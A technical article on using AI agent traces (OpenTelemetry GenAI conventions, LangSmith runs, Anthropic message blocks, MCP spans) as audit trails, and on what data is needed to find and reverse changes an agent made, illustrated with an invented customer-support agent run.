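# AI agent traces as records for auditing and reversing changes

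## Traces, audit trails and what reversing a change requires

Agent tracing means recording what an AI agent does while it works on a task, including the text sent to the language model, the tools the model calls, the results they return, and how long each step takes and how much it costs. Developers read these records, called traces, mainly to find faults. But an agent that can call tools can also change customer records, files or payments, and when it changes the wrong ones, the trace is an obvious place to look for what happened. Finding and undoing every change is harder than finding a fault, and it requires information that the designers of tracing tools had little reason to collect.

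An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as programs that receive inputs, analyse data and act by calling tools or other agents. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and its arguments, the values to pass to it. An ordinary program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. In the common ReAct pattern (short for "reason and act"), the model picks one action, looks at the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. An agent run is one such execution, from the request to its end. Many tool calls only read information, but others act on the world. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the examples of emailing a colleague and completing a financial transaction.

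Because the model chooses its actions during the run, the sequence isn't known in advance. Perera and colleagues point out that a developer writing the undo code beforehand would have to anticipate every path the agent might take, which they consider untenable. Undoing a run therefore requires a record of that particular run.

### How tracing works

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats and code for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, the record of one timed operation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start time, an end time and a status. It also has its own identifier, along with the identifiers of the trace it belongs to and of its parent span, which records the operation that caused it. Attributes add details as named values, such as the name of a tool.

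All spans with the same trace identifier make up one trace, and their parent identifiers arrange them in a tree. The span without a parent is the root. In the trace of an agent run, the root would normally cover the whole run, with a child span for each model call and tool call. If a tool queries a database, that query may have its own span one level below. For a trace to cover several programs, each program must pass the trace identifier along with its request. If one operation queues a job that another program picks up later, a developer can connect the two traces with a link.

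In OpenTelemetry, the status has three possible values. Unset, the default, means the operation finished without an error. Error means something went wrong, and Ok means a developer explicitly marked the operation as successful.

Spans come from instrumentation, which is code in the application or one of its libraries that opens a span when an operation begins and closes it when the operation ends. The application then sends its spans, often to the OpenTelemetry Collector. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* divides the Collector into receivers, which take the data in, optional processors, and exporters, which send the data to its destination. That destination is typically a trace store, the database or platform where developers search and read traces. Processors matter most for anyone who wants a complete record, because they can add or remove a span's attributes and can drop data altogether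 if the operator has set up filtering or sampling (keeping only some of the traces).

The design is older than AI agents. Google built a tracing system called Dapper because a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, and an engineer who saw only that the search was slow could not tell which service was causing the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the system after more than two years in production. Dapper already had spans, parent identifiers and trace trees, and a pipeline that moved spans from local log files to a central store.

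Dapper deliberately recorded very little. When Google's engineers traced every request on a web search cluster, average delay rose by 16.3%. When they traced one request in 1,024, the effect was too small to measure, and the first production version used that rate. Dapper stored the names of the procedures that programs called on one another but none of the data passed between them, because that data might include information that engineers working on performance weren't authorized to see. Developers could add their own notes, up to a size limit. The average stored span took up 426 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph.

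### What developers use agent traces for

Diagnosing slow responses is still a large part of what traces are used for. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* begins with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. A developer can use the times on the spans to work out whether the model was slow, a tool was slow, or the agent kept repeating a failed step. The spans also include counts of tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers usually charge. They include the full text of prompts, tool calls and tool results only if the operator opts in.

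*What Is AI Observability?* (Imoh, 2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of an application that sends all 50 pages of a document to a model to find one sentence. The servers look healthy, but the bill goes up. Traces also help developers check quality. A request can return a success code even when the answer is wrong, and developers can compare traces from before and after a change of prompt or model to see whether the answers got worse.

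Imoh also recommends traces for accountability, meaning that a company can use them to find an agent's errors, assess security risks and meet compliance requirements. Accountability requires a much more complete record than the other uses do. A developer looking for wasted tokens, for example, can do without most of the record.

### Debugging traces, audit trails and change records

The same tool call can appear in a debugging trace, an audit trail and a change record, which people keep for different reasons.

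A debugging trace helps a developer explain behaviour. It can skip most runs and leave out most of the content and still be useful, as Dapper was.

An audit trail is a record meant to be complete and protected from alteration, so that other people can establish who did what. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, requires it to be independently verifiable and sufficient to reconstruct a transaction from start to final result. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) ask for comprehensive coverage, a reliable order of events, and tamper-evident entries, which nobody can alter without leaving a sign. They are writing about a model's life cycle, from training data to deployment, rather than an agent's tool calls, but the same properties would matter for both. Agent traces seldom seem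 to be tamper-evident. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing and related subjects and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. They chose those works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems.

A change record contains enough information to find one change and reverse it. An audit trail may lack that information. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards institute, recommended that the trail for some sensitive applications capture "before" and "after" pictures of each modified record, though it warned that this could take a lot of resources. It also noted that administrators could use a record of changes to reconstruct a damaged file. The basic requirement in NIST's current catalogue of security controls is narrower. As reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability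 (AU)*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, it covers the type of event, the time, the place, the source, the outcome and the identities involved. It does not include the state of the data before the event, though organisations can add items.

An entry for a deletion could therefore contain everything on that list, and might satisfy an auditor, yet include none of the deleted record. Conversely, a plain table of old values that any administrator could edit would be enough to restore the data but would be poor evidence in a dispute.

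*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between covered and recoverable actions. If a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data, the action is covered but not recoverable. The paper also proves that if a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" depends on a field that the record format lacks, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. Similarly, a trace that doesn't include the old values can't be used to restore them, however many spans it has.

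### An invented example: the support agent

The following case is invented. A company uses an agent for customer support. In one run of 40 minutes the agent makes 50 tool calls:

- 38 calls read data and change nothing.
- 10 calls each update one customer record.
- 1 call is a bulk delete. Its argument is a list of 1,200 record identifiers of 36 characters each.
- 1 call asks a payment provider to refund a customer. The call times out, so the agent's program receives an error, although the provider has in fact carried out the refund.

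Later the company finds that the agent was working from a mistaken instruction, and wants to put everything back.

Twelve of the 50 calls changed something. If the ten updates were to ten different records, the company has 1,211 things to repair: 1,200 deleted records, ten altered ones and a payment. All 1,200 deletions came from one call, which has a single span in the trace. The identifiers in that call come to 43,200 characters without the punctuation between them, about a hundred times the size of Dapper's average span.

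### What a reversal needs

For each change, the person or program doing the repair needs to know several things, and one more about the set as a whole.

- The action. An update, a deletion and a payment each call for a different remedy.
- The exact target, which means the identifier of the record and also the system and account it belongs to. "A customer record" is no use, and neither is a count of 1,200.
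- The full arguments. NIST's bulletin makes the point with a command to delete a file: it is far more useful to know that a user tried to delete a log file than to know only that the user issued a delete command.
- The prior state, or what the target contained immediately before the change. The arguments of an update normally hold the new value. The old one has to come from somewhere else, such as a version history or a copy saved before the call.
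- The outcome, meaning what the call did to the target system, as distinct from what the tool returned. In the example the tool returned an error and the customer received the money. The outcome also includes anything that the call created. To cancel a flight, as Perera and colleagues note, a program needs the confirmation reference from the response to the booking.
- The order. Suppose that one update changes a field from A to B and a second changes it from B to C. Undoing the second and then the first restores A, while undoing them the other way round leaves B. Timestamps help less than one might expect, since spans can come from machines whose clocks disagree, a problem that Sigelman and colleagues had to allow for in Dapper.
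- The responsible identity. Without it nobody can separate the agent's edits from those that a human colleague made to the same records on the same afternoon. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that can run from a user through an agent and a tool to an outside service, and logs that show only the last caller in it.
- Assurance that no change is missing. This belongs to the record as a whole, and no single span can provide it.

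The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

Even a perfect record may not be enough to reverse a change. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly: the prior state must be fully recorded, whoever performs the repair must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. They observe that an audit log may meet only the first condition. The company in the example could recreate its 1,200 deleted records if it had their contents and the authority to write them back. The refund fails the third condition because the customer has the money.

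The only option in such a case is compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one but may leave a difference behind. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s, where a "saga" was a long transaction split into short ones, each with an operation to undo its effects. Here the company might ask the customer to pay again, which is not the same as never having issued the refund. Small differences can remain even in simple technical settings. When Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in a SQLite database and then removed the table, an empty internal table was left behind.

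If the company reset the support agent to the start of its conversation, that would not restore the missing records either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which is data that a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made outside itself, which a program can reverse only in part.

Reversing an agent's change is harder when other people have made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of restoring a text file after an agent's edit, including cases in which someone else had edited the file in the meantime. Putting back the saved copy of the whole file restored the original text but wiped out the later work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. These were small trials on synthetic files, but they illustrate a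 general problem. Even with a record of the prior state, whoever reverses a change must also check the current state.

How often agents take irreversible actions is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 collections into five classes, the lowest of which is for read-only tools. Of the 203 tools above that class, they put 115 in the highest, which covers irreversible actions and any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the two researchers rechecked a sample, again with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings stayed the same, and most of the others became more severe. The labels also describe what the tools can do, not how often a company's agents use them.

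### Why debugging can work from examples

Dapper discarded more than 99.9% of requests and was still valuable, and Sigelman and colleagues explain why. In a busy service, an important pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. Suppose that a fault affects 10,000 requests and the system keeps one in 1,024. On average about ten faulty requests end up in the store, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10,000. One good example may be all that a developer needs, since the same correction to the code will serve every later request. (For services with little traffic the argument is weaker, and Google was moving to higher sampling rates for those.)

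None of this applies to reversing a change. The support agent's run happened only once, and at Dapper's original sampling rate, the chance that its trace was stored would be about 0.1%. A developer can understand other slow queries after seeing one, but restoring 1,200 deleted records requires the contents of every record, because the last one can't be reconstructed from the other 1,199.

Small gaps in the record also add up. Suppose each call that changes something has a 99% chance of leaving a usable record, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve such calls in the example leave usable records is then about 89%. Over a hundred similar runs, the company should expect about twelve calls without a usable record, and any of them could be a bulk delete.

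In a trace, an unrecorded action looks the same as one that never happened. This limits Nian and colleagues' measure of how much of a run the record covers. Without explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an approval step didn't happen or just wasn't recorded, a problem they leave open. Google's Dapper team had a similar problem years earlier. They believed that nearly every production process at the company supported tracing, but they could only estimate the figure because Dapper couldn't detect processes that produced no trace data.

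## How OpenTelemetry describes an agent's tool calls

Developers can attach any attributes they like to a span, but if one team stores a tool's name as `tool` and another as `function_name`, nobody can search both teams' traces with the same query. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for spans and attributes. Its conventions for generative AI (GenAI) cover model calls, agents and tools, and most of their attribute names begin with `gen_ai.`. People who write tracing libraries work from these conventions, so most libraries are unlikely to collect information that has no standard name, even if it is needed to reverse a change.

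### One update as a tree of spans

In the invented support agent's run, ten tool calls each update one customer record. Suppose that the agent's program reaches the customer database through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. If both the agent's program and the server have instrumentation, the spans around one update could look like this:

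```
invoke_agent support-agent             INTERNAL
├── chat example-model                 CLIENT
├── execute_tool update_customer       INTERNAL
│   └── tools/call update_customer     SERVER
└── chat example-model                 CLIENT
```

The right-hand column gives the span kind. CLIENT means a request to another program, SERVER means the handling of such a request, and INTERNAL means work inside one program.

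The `invoke_agent` span covers the whole agent run. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 text requires it to include the names of the operation and the model provider, plus the agent's identifier, name and version where available. Its kind is INTERNAL when the agent runs inside the company's own program and CLIENT when the company calls a remote service such as AWS Bedrock Agents. With a remote service, the company's trace may contain only this span, because the tool calls happen on the provider's machines and the company sees them only if the provider passes on its spans.

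The conventions have no dedicated identifier for an agent run, so the trace identifier is normally used to identify it. If a run stops to wait for a person and continues the next day under a new trace, the conversation identifier, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, may be the only thing the two traces share.

Each call to the model has a `chat` span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists separate attributes for the model that the program requested and the model that responded, which can differ. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database company, shows a request for `gpt-4o` answered by `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The span also has token counts and the reason the model stopped, which is a value such as `tool_calls` when the model stops to call a tool. By default, the span shows that the model asked for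 a tool but not which one, because the tool's name and arguments are part of the model's output, which the instrumentation captures only if the operator opts in.

The `execute_tool` span covers the next step, in which a program carries out the update. Its `gen_ai.tool.call.id` attribute matches the identifier in the model's request, so an investigator who has both can look for requests with no matching span. In those cases, the program may have rejected the request, or it may have run the tool without instrumentation.

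If the operator has opted in, the next `chat` span contains a second copy of the same information, because a program usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, including earlier tool calls and their results. OpenTelemetry requires instrumentation to record those messages in the order the program sent them, which gives some evidence of the order of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on clocks. This evidence is weaker when the program runs several tools at once, since the messages may not be in the order the tools finished.

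### Which tool calls get a span

Whether `execute_tool` spans exist depends on who wrote the code that runs the tools. According to OpenTelemetry, instrumentation that can trace tool execution should do so unless something else reliably does. But applications often run tools in their own code, and in that case, OpenTelemetry only encourages developers to add the spans by hand.

A trace can easily lack spans for tool calls. Greptime shows how a Python developer can instrument calls to OpenAI's models with one line of code, but that line covers only requests to OpenAI. If the model then asks for an update and the company's own function writes to its database, the instrumentation library wouldn't create a span for that function. The trace would look complete because it included every model call, but it would show none of the changes.

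A gateway, a server that forwards a company's requests to model providers, also misses some activity. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) warns that tools that run inside the application and calls that bypass the gateway need their own instrumentation.

### Client and server spans in MCP

MCP programs exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a format in which one program names a procedure for another to run. To use a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. According to Greptime, agents and MCP servers at first tended to produce two unconnected traces because the client didn't pass along its trace identifier. An investigator could see that the agent had asked for an update and that the server had carried one out, but couldn't show that they were the same update.

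The client can fix this by putting the trace identifiers in the message's `_meta` field. The Model Context Protocol project has accepted this as a final standard, and noted that its C# library and others already worked that way. A Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) does the same. When both sides support this, the server's span becomes a child of the client's. MCP spans can also include the session ID, protocol version and JSON-RPC request ID, which could help someone match a span to the server's own log.

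The same update can appear under different names. If a span for the tool's execution already exists, as in the tree above, the MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to that span instead of creating another. If no such span exists, it creates a CLIENT span named `tools/call update_customer`, which a search for names beginning with `execute_tool` would miss. In Greptime's example the span still has `execute_tool` as its operation name, so searching by that attribute is safer.

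When the agent and the MCP server are both instrumented, ten updates produce ten spans on each side, so counting every span that contains `update_customer` gives 20. Excluding the SERVER spans removes the duplicates, but it also discards the only record of any call whose client had no instrumentation.

Support for these spans has been uneven. According to a feature request to OpenTelemetry for shared Python code, every MCP library had to build its own version, and these versions could diverge from the conventions. In one case, spans for listing a server's tools had appeared as "unknown".

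### The `execute_tool` span, attribute by attribute

Each attribute has a requirement level, which tells the authors of instrumentation when to set it:

- Required attributes must always be present.
- Conditionally required attributes must be present when a stated condition holds, for example that the operation ended in an error.
- Recommended attributes should be present by default if the instrumentation can get the value easily.
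- Opt-in attributes should be present only if the user has asked for them.

These are instructions to programmers. The Collector doesn't turn a span away because a required attribute is missing.

Suppose that one of the ten updates sets a customer's status to "closed". The span's own fields and the eight attributes that OpenTelemetry listed for it in April 2026 would look like this, with invented values:

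| Field or attribute | Value for this update | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool update_customer` | |
| Span kind | INTERNAL | |
| Identifiers | This span, its parent and the trace | |
| Start and end | 10:14:03.120 and 10:14:03.385 | |
| Status | Unset | |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Required |
| `error.type` | Absent, since there was no error | Conditionally required |
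| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `update_customer` | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_7Qd2` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | "Change fields of one customer record" | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `{"customer_id": "7d0c2f4e-58b1-4a6f-9e37-c1b2a4d80e65", "status": "closed"}` | Opt-in |
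| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `{"updated": 1}` | Opt-in |

Without the last two rows, an investigator can learn that the program ran `update_customer` at 10:14 and got no error, but not which customer it changed or what the new status was. The old status isn't in any row, so the investigator can't tell whether the account was active, suspended or already closed before the change.

The default span for the bulk delete would be just as short, with the name of the deletion tool and the times. It would look the same whether the call deleted one record or 1,200, because the record identifiers are in the arguments, which the default span omits. The span for the refund would have an `error.type` such as `timeout` and nothing to suggest that the customer had received the money. It would normally have no result, even if the operator had opted in to recording results, because OpenTelemetry defines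 the result attribute only for successful calls.

OpenTelemetry recommends recording a tool call's arguments as structured data, with each argument in a separate field, but allows a single string where spans in a given programming language can't yet hold structured values. A repair program that reads arguments from traces has to handle both forms.

### What has no standard name

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists all of these attributes. At about version 1.41, shortly before the conventions moved to a new location, it had 50 current attributes. Twelve describe the request to the model, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Seven others concern tools. The table compares the list with what is needed to reverse a change. It also includes evidence of approval and a key that prevents repeated execution, which both help with repairs.

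| Needed for a reversal | Nearest standard attribute or field | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool name and description | Whether the tool changes anything |
| Exact target | None of its own | A standard place for the record, system and account |
| Full arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Nothing, if the operator opted in and the value is complete |
| Prior state | None | Everything |
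| Outcome | Error type and returned result | The effect on the target system |
| Order | Start and end times | A sequence number |
| Responsible identity | Agent identifier, name and version | The user or account whose authority the agent used |
| Assurance that no change is missing | None | A count or other check on the whole set |
| Approval | None | Who approved the call, and when |
| Key against repeated execution | None | The key that the program sent to the target system |

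Of the support agent's 50 calls, 38 only read data, and whoever does the repair has to find the other 12. OpenTelemetry has no attribute that separates reads from writes. The tool type mainly describes where and how a tool runs. A "function" runs on the client's side, an "extension" calls outside services from the agent's side, and a "datastore" tool gives access to data. OpenTelemetry's description of datastore tools mentions both queries and "knowledge updates", so even that value covers reading and writing. The investigator has to sort the tools by name, but a tool called `run_sql` could read or write.

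The target is usually somewhere in the arguments, but each tool has its own format. One tool may use `customer_id`, another a list called `ids` and a third `payment_ref`, so a program that collects every affected record has to handle the format of every tool. The conventions have an opt-in attribute for tool definitions, which can include a description of each argument. That would help with these differences, but not with an instruction such as "delete all customers inactive since March", because the arguments contain no identifiers and the database selects the records while running the command.

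Two OpenTelemetry attributes identify data sources or resources, but neither is intended to name the target of a tool call. `gen_ai.data_source.id` identifies a store from which an agent takes information, such as a database or document collection, but not a record within it. It also isn't on OpenTelemetry's list of attributes for the `execute_tool` span. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* includes `mcp.resource.uri`, whose examples include the address of a database's customer schema, but that attribute is for requests that name a resource, and a `tools/call` request names a tool. If the database library beneath the tool has its own instrumentation, its span is a more promising source. It may identify the database and even contain the command, but not the values the command replaced.

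The agent's identity is on the `invoke_agent` span, and the April list for `execute_tool` doesn't repeat it, so an investigator who starts with only the tool's span must follow the parent identifiers up to find out which agent ran it. The GenAI conventions don't include an attribute for the user, though a developer can add one of OpenTelemetry's general user attributes. Approval has no standard attribute, so Nian and colleagues' proof about missing fields applies to any rule that requires approval. Approvals may well be recorded elsewhere. For example, Wang describes TrueFoundry's own agent software as producing an event for each one.

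The last row refers to the idempotency key, a value that many payment systems accept with a request. The caller sends the same key again if it retries, so the system recognises it and doesn't carry out the request twice. If the support agent's program had retried the refund after the timeout, the trace would show two refund calls, and without the key nobody could tell from the trace whether the customer had received one refund or two. The tool call identifier isn't a reliable substitute, because it identifies the model's request and the payment provider may never see it. A program that retries automatically might keep the same identifier, but if the model itself decides to try again, the new request gets a new one.

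Developers can fill any of these gaps with custom attributes, which Wang recommends using alongside the standard ones. Adding an approval or an idempotency key might take a line or two of code, since the program already has the value. Recording prior state is harder because the program has to read each record before changing it, and for the bulk delete it would have to read 1,200 records. Even then, no other company's software could interpret the custom attributes.

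### From version 1.36 to a separate repository

OpenTelemetry set up a GenAI working group in April 2024, at first to describe calls to language models. Greptime lists what changed in each later version.

Version 1.36 is the baseline for existing instrumentation. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how instrumentation records conversations. Previously, instrumentation produced a separate event for every message, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls. The attributes for arguments and results seem to date from this version. If so, a library that still follows 1.36 has no standard way to record either on the tool's span. Version 1.39 added the MCP conventions, and 1.40 added a span for retrieving documents.

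Version 1.41 required the `execute_tool` span's name to include the tool's name, which the April text had only recommended. It also added a span for workflows, in which the developer fixes the steps in advance, and split `invoke_agent` into separate definitions for remote and local agents. The remote definition no longer lists the responding model as an attribute, so a company that calls a remote agent might have no standard record of which model chose the actions.

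Even the one required attribute may be missing from spans produced by older libraries, because it was added to an existing definition. The change is recorded in OpenTelemetry's change note *Add operation name and tool type attributes for Execute tool span*.

OpenTelemetry then moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository, an online store for the text and its history. It created the repository on 5 May 2026, and by late May there were 123 open issues there (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Version 1.42 of the main conventions marked the old definitions as moved, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, states that nobody maintains the page any longer. According to Wang, the purpose was to let the GenAI conventions develop at their own pace. When Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026, it had no official release, and the conventions were still in "Development",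 the status OpenTelemetry gives to definitions that may still change. There seems to have been no release since.

The OpenTelemetry conventions have grown since version 1.41. Wang lists operations for planning and for an agent's memory that are not in that version's list. The memory operations could help with reversal, because someone may also want to undo what an agent writes to its own memory. Wang mentions no attributes for prior state or approval, but the summary is too short to cover every attribute.

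### How a renamed attribute hides older traces

When OpenTelemetry changes its attribute names, existing traces keep the old ones. Suppose the company has used an xAI model since January, at 1,000 runs a month. Its libraries followed version 1.36 of the conventions until the end of June, when a developer switched them to the newer names. At the end of August, the company finds a fault in the way it called xAI and wants to check every run that might have made a wrong change. A saved query for spans where `gen_ai.provider.name` is `x_ai` returns 2,000 runs, a plausible number, and no error. It misses the 6,000 runs from January to June because their spans record the provider under `gen_ai.system`.

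Searching for `x_ai` under either name still returns 2,000 results, because OpenTelemetry changed the value as well as the attribute's name. The older attribute's value for xAI is `xai`, without the underscore. Other changes are harder to translate. OpenTelemetry removed `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion`, which held the text sent to the model and its reply, and lists no replacement attribute for either. It directs developers to events instead, which are separate records that a company may store elsewhere.

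OpenTelemetry says that instrumentation following version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions should not change its default output, so that updating a library doesn't break existing dashboards. A user who wants the newer names has to add the value `gen_ai_latest_experimental` to the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting.

But newer libraries can start with the newer names, so a single trace may contain both. The setting replaces the old names with the new ones, with no transition period in which spans have both. "Latest" means the latest version that each library supports, which may be 1.37 in one and 1.41 in another.

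OpenLLMetry, a community project that instruments many model providers, similarly made breaking changes in version 0.5 of its attribute-name package to match OpenTelemetry's names. Its *Migration Guide* covers these changes. At least one package that depends on the attribute-name package was restricted to versions below 0.5 at the same time, so its users remain on the older names.

Greptime thinks building on the conventions now is a reasonable bet because the main concepts have settled, even if the names haven't. Wang advises companies to treat the attributes they produce as a versioned interface and to test them. Both sources come from companies that sell products in this field, but their advice seems sound for debugging, where most of the interesting traces are days old. Following it is riskier for a company that may have to search a year of traces to find every change an agent made.

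OpenTelemetry's general way of handling renamed attributes is the schema URL, a web address that data can include to identify the version of the conventions it follows. A program can use it to look up the changes between versions. In June 2026, the schema URL section on the front page of the new GenAI repository contained only "TODO". A company that wants to search its older traces reliably therefore needs its own record of which library versions and settings produced them.

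## Vendor trace formats and what can be reconstructed from each

Tracing platforms and model providers have their own formats for describing an agent's work, in addition to the OpenTelemetry conventions. Software often converts a trace from one format to another before anyone reads it. A company that has to undo an agent run can therefore get from the trace only the details that each format can record and that any conversion keeps.

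### Runs, spans and steps

The basic record in LangSmith, LangChain's tracing platform, is the run, which covers one unit of work, such as a model call or a tool call. LangChain likens a run to a span in OpenTelemetry. Its *Run (span) data format* lists a run's fields, which include the type (`tool` for a tool call), start and end times, inputs, outputs, an error message, and the identifiers of the parent run and the trace. Inputs and outputs are ordinary fields, whereas the OpenTelemetry conventions make a tool's arguments and result opt-in.

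Some fields link to inputs and outputs stored in S3, Amazon's file storage service. A company that archives its runs would have to copy those files too. Otherwise, its archive might have only a dead link to the list of 1,200 deleted records.

LangSmith's `dotted_order` field partly solves the problem of order. It joins the start time and identifier of every run from the root of the tree down to the current one, so sorting by it arranges runs by their place in the tree and then by time. This depends on accurate clocks, and a database may have applied the changes in a different order from the one in which the calls began.

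*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) summarises the documentation of several other formats. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has a separate type of span for each kind of activity. Tool calls produce function spans, model calls produce generation spans, and handoffs (when one agent passes the task to another) and guardrails (automatic checks on what an agent receives or produces) have their own types. Tracing is on by default, but a developer can switch it off for a whole program.

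AWS Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for hosting agents, returns a trace with each response. The trace is made up of records of the agent's steps, each with one of seven types, including orchestration, guardrail and failure. An investigator may therefore have to combine two records to find out whether a check came before an action. Amazon's newer AgentCore service groups its data into sessions, traces and spans, so the two services can need different queries.

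Langfuse, Arize Phoenix and Datadog all accept OpenTelemetry spans, but they don't all use the same attribute names. Chatwoot's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation* shows how a Ruby developer can send spans to Langfuse with extra attributes such as `langfuse.user.id` and `langfuse.session.id`. `langfuse.user.id` identifies the user, which the GenAI conventions don't cover, but another platform may not recognise the name.

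Arize, the company behind Phoenix, maintains OpenInference, a set of instrumentation libraries with their own attribute names. These libraries also work with other platforms. Langfuse, for example, shows how to use one to trace programs built with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. If an argument is missing from the trace stored in Langfuse, the cause could be the SDK, the OpenInference library or Langfuse itself.

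A single platform can also collect traces in quite different ways. In July 2026, Langfuse listed nine integrations with coding agents and other developer tools. It collects data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a script that runs after each response; from OpenAI's Codex through a plugin; and from GitHub Copilot through its own OpenTelemetry export. The script can presumably use only what Claude Code saved from the finished response, while instrumentation inside an agent can time each step as it happens.

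### Tool calls as messages

In Anthropic's interface for its Claude models, the conversation itself is the record. To call a tool, the model includes a `tool_use` block with the tool's name and arguments in its reply. The application that called the model usually runs the tool and returns the result in a `tool_result` block, though Anthropic runs some tools on its own servers. As Solozobov points out, there is no separate trace object, so an investigator has to go through the message history. The evidence from the Model Context Protocol also consists of individual messages that someone has to piece together.

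Unlike a default OpenTelemetry span, a message history includes a tool call's arguments and result. The `tool_use` block must contain the arguments, exactly as the model wrote them, because the application needs them to run the tool. The `tool_result` block contains the result exactly as the model received it. But the blocks have no start or end times, and they contain no direct evidence that the tool ran. A `tool_use` block shows only that the model requested the call, and the application writes the `tool_result` block, so a fault in the application could put the wrong result there.

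A message history may also happen to contain some prior state. If one of the invented support agent's 38 read-only calls looked up a customer before the agent closed the account, the result may include the old status, which the company could then restore. This works only for fields that the lookup returned, and only if nobody changed them between the lookup and the update. It's unlikely to help with the bulk delete, since the agent would have had to read all 1,200 records in full first. The same method works with any format that includes tool results, but not with spans that omit them.

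### One update in three formats

Suppose that the support agent closes a customer's account, as in the earlier table of attributes. All the values below are invented, and most identifiers are shorter than real ones. In Anthropic's format, the update consists of two blocks:

```
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_7Qd2", "name": "update_customer",
 "input": {"customer_id": "7d0c2f4e-58b1-4a6f-9e37-c1b2a4d80e65",
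           "status": "closed"}}

{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_7Qd2",
 "content": "{\"updated\": 1}"}
```

In LangSmith it is one run:

```
{"id": "a41f", "name": "update_customer", "run_type": "tool",
 "start_time": "2026-08-12T10:14:03.120",
 "end_time": "2026-08-12T10:14:03.385",
 "inputs": {"customer_id": "7d0c2f4e-58b1-4a6f-9e37-c1b2a4d80e65",
            "status": "closed"},
 "outputs": {"updated": 1}, "error": null,
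 "parent_run_id": "9b07", "trace_id": "9b07",
 "dotted_order": "20260812T100211000000Z9b07.20260812T101403120000Za41f"}
```

The default OpenTelemetry span is shorter:

```
name:                   execute_tool update_customer
trace, span, parent:    4c9e, 7a10, 22d5
start, end:             10:14:03.120, 10:14:03.385
status:                 Unset
gen_ai.operation.name:  execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name:       update_customer
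gen_ai.tool.call.id:    call_7Qd2
```

Converting the message blocks to the default span drops the customer's identifier and the new status unless the operator has opted in to recording arguments.

Converting the blocks to a LangSmith run preserves the arguments, but the run has no obvious field for `call_7Qd2`, the identifier that connects the request to its result. The converter could put it in the general-purpose `extra` field or discard it. Without the identifier, someone who finds two similar updates in the message history may not be able to tell which one the run describes.

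OpenTelemetry has no standard field for LangSmith's `dotted_order`, but most of its information survives conversion in the start times and parent identifiers. Errors are a more serious problem because LangSmith's `error` field holds a message, while OpenTelemetry's `error.type` holds only a short category such as `timeout`. If the error from the support agent's refund call included the payment provider's reference number, a converter that kept only the category would lose that number, which would be the quickest way to find out whether the customer had received the money.

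All three records lack the customer's old status, so no conversion between them can recover it.

### How Honeycomb translates Claude Code's spans

Claude Code exports OpenTelemetry spans under its own names. According to Anthropic, each prompt starts a `claude_code.interaction` span, with a `claude_code.llm_request` span for each call to the model and a `claude_code.tool` span for each tool call. The tool span has two child spans, one for the wait for a permission decision and one for the tool's execution. Programs built with the Claude Agent SDK produce the same spans because the SDK runs Claude Code in the background. The span names may change between releases.

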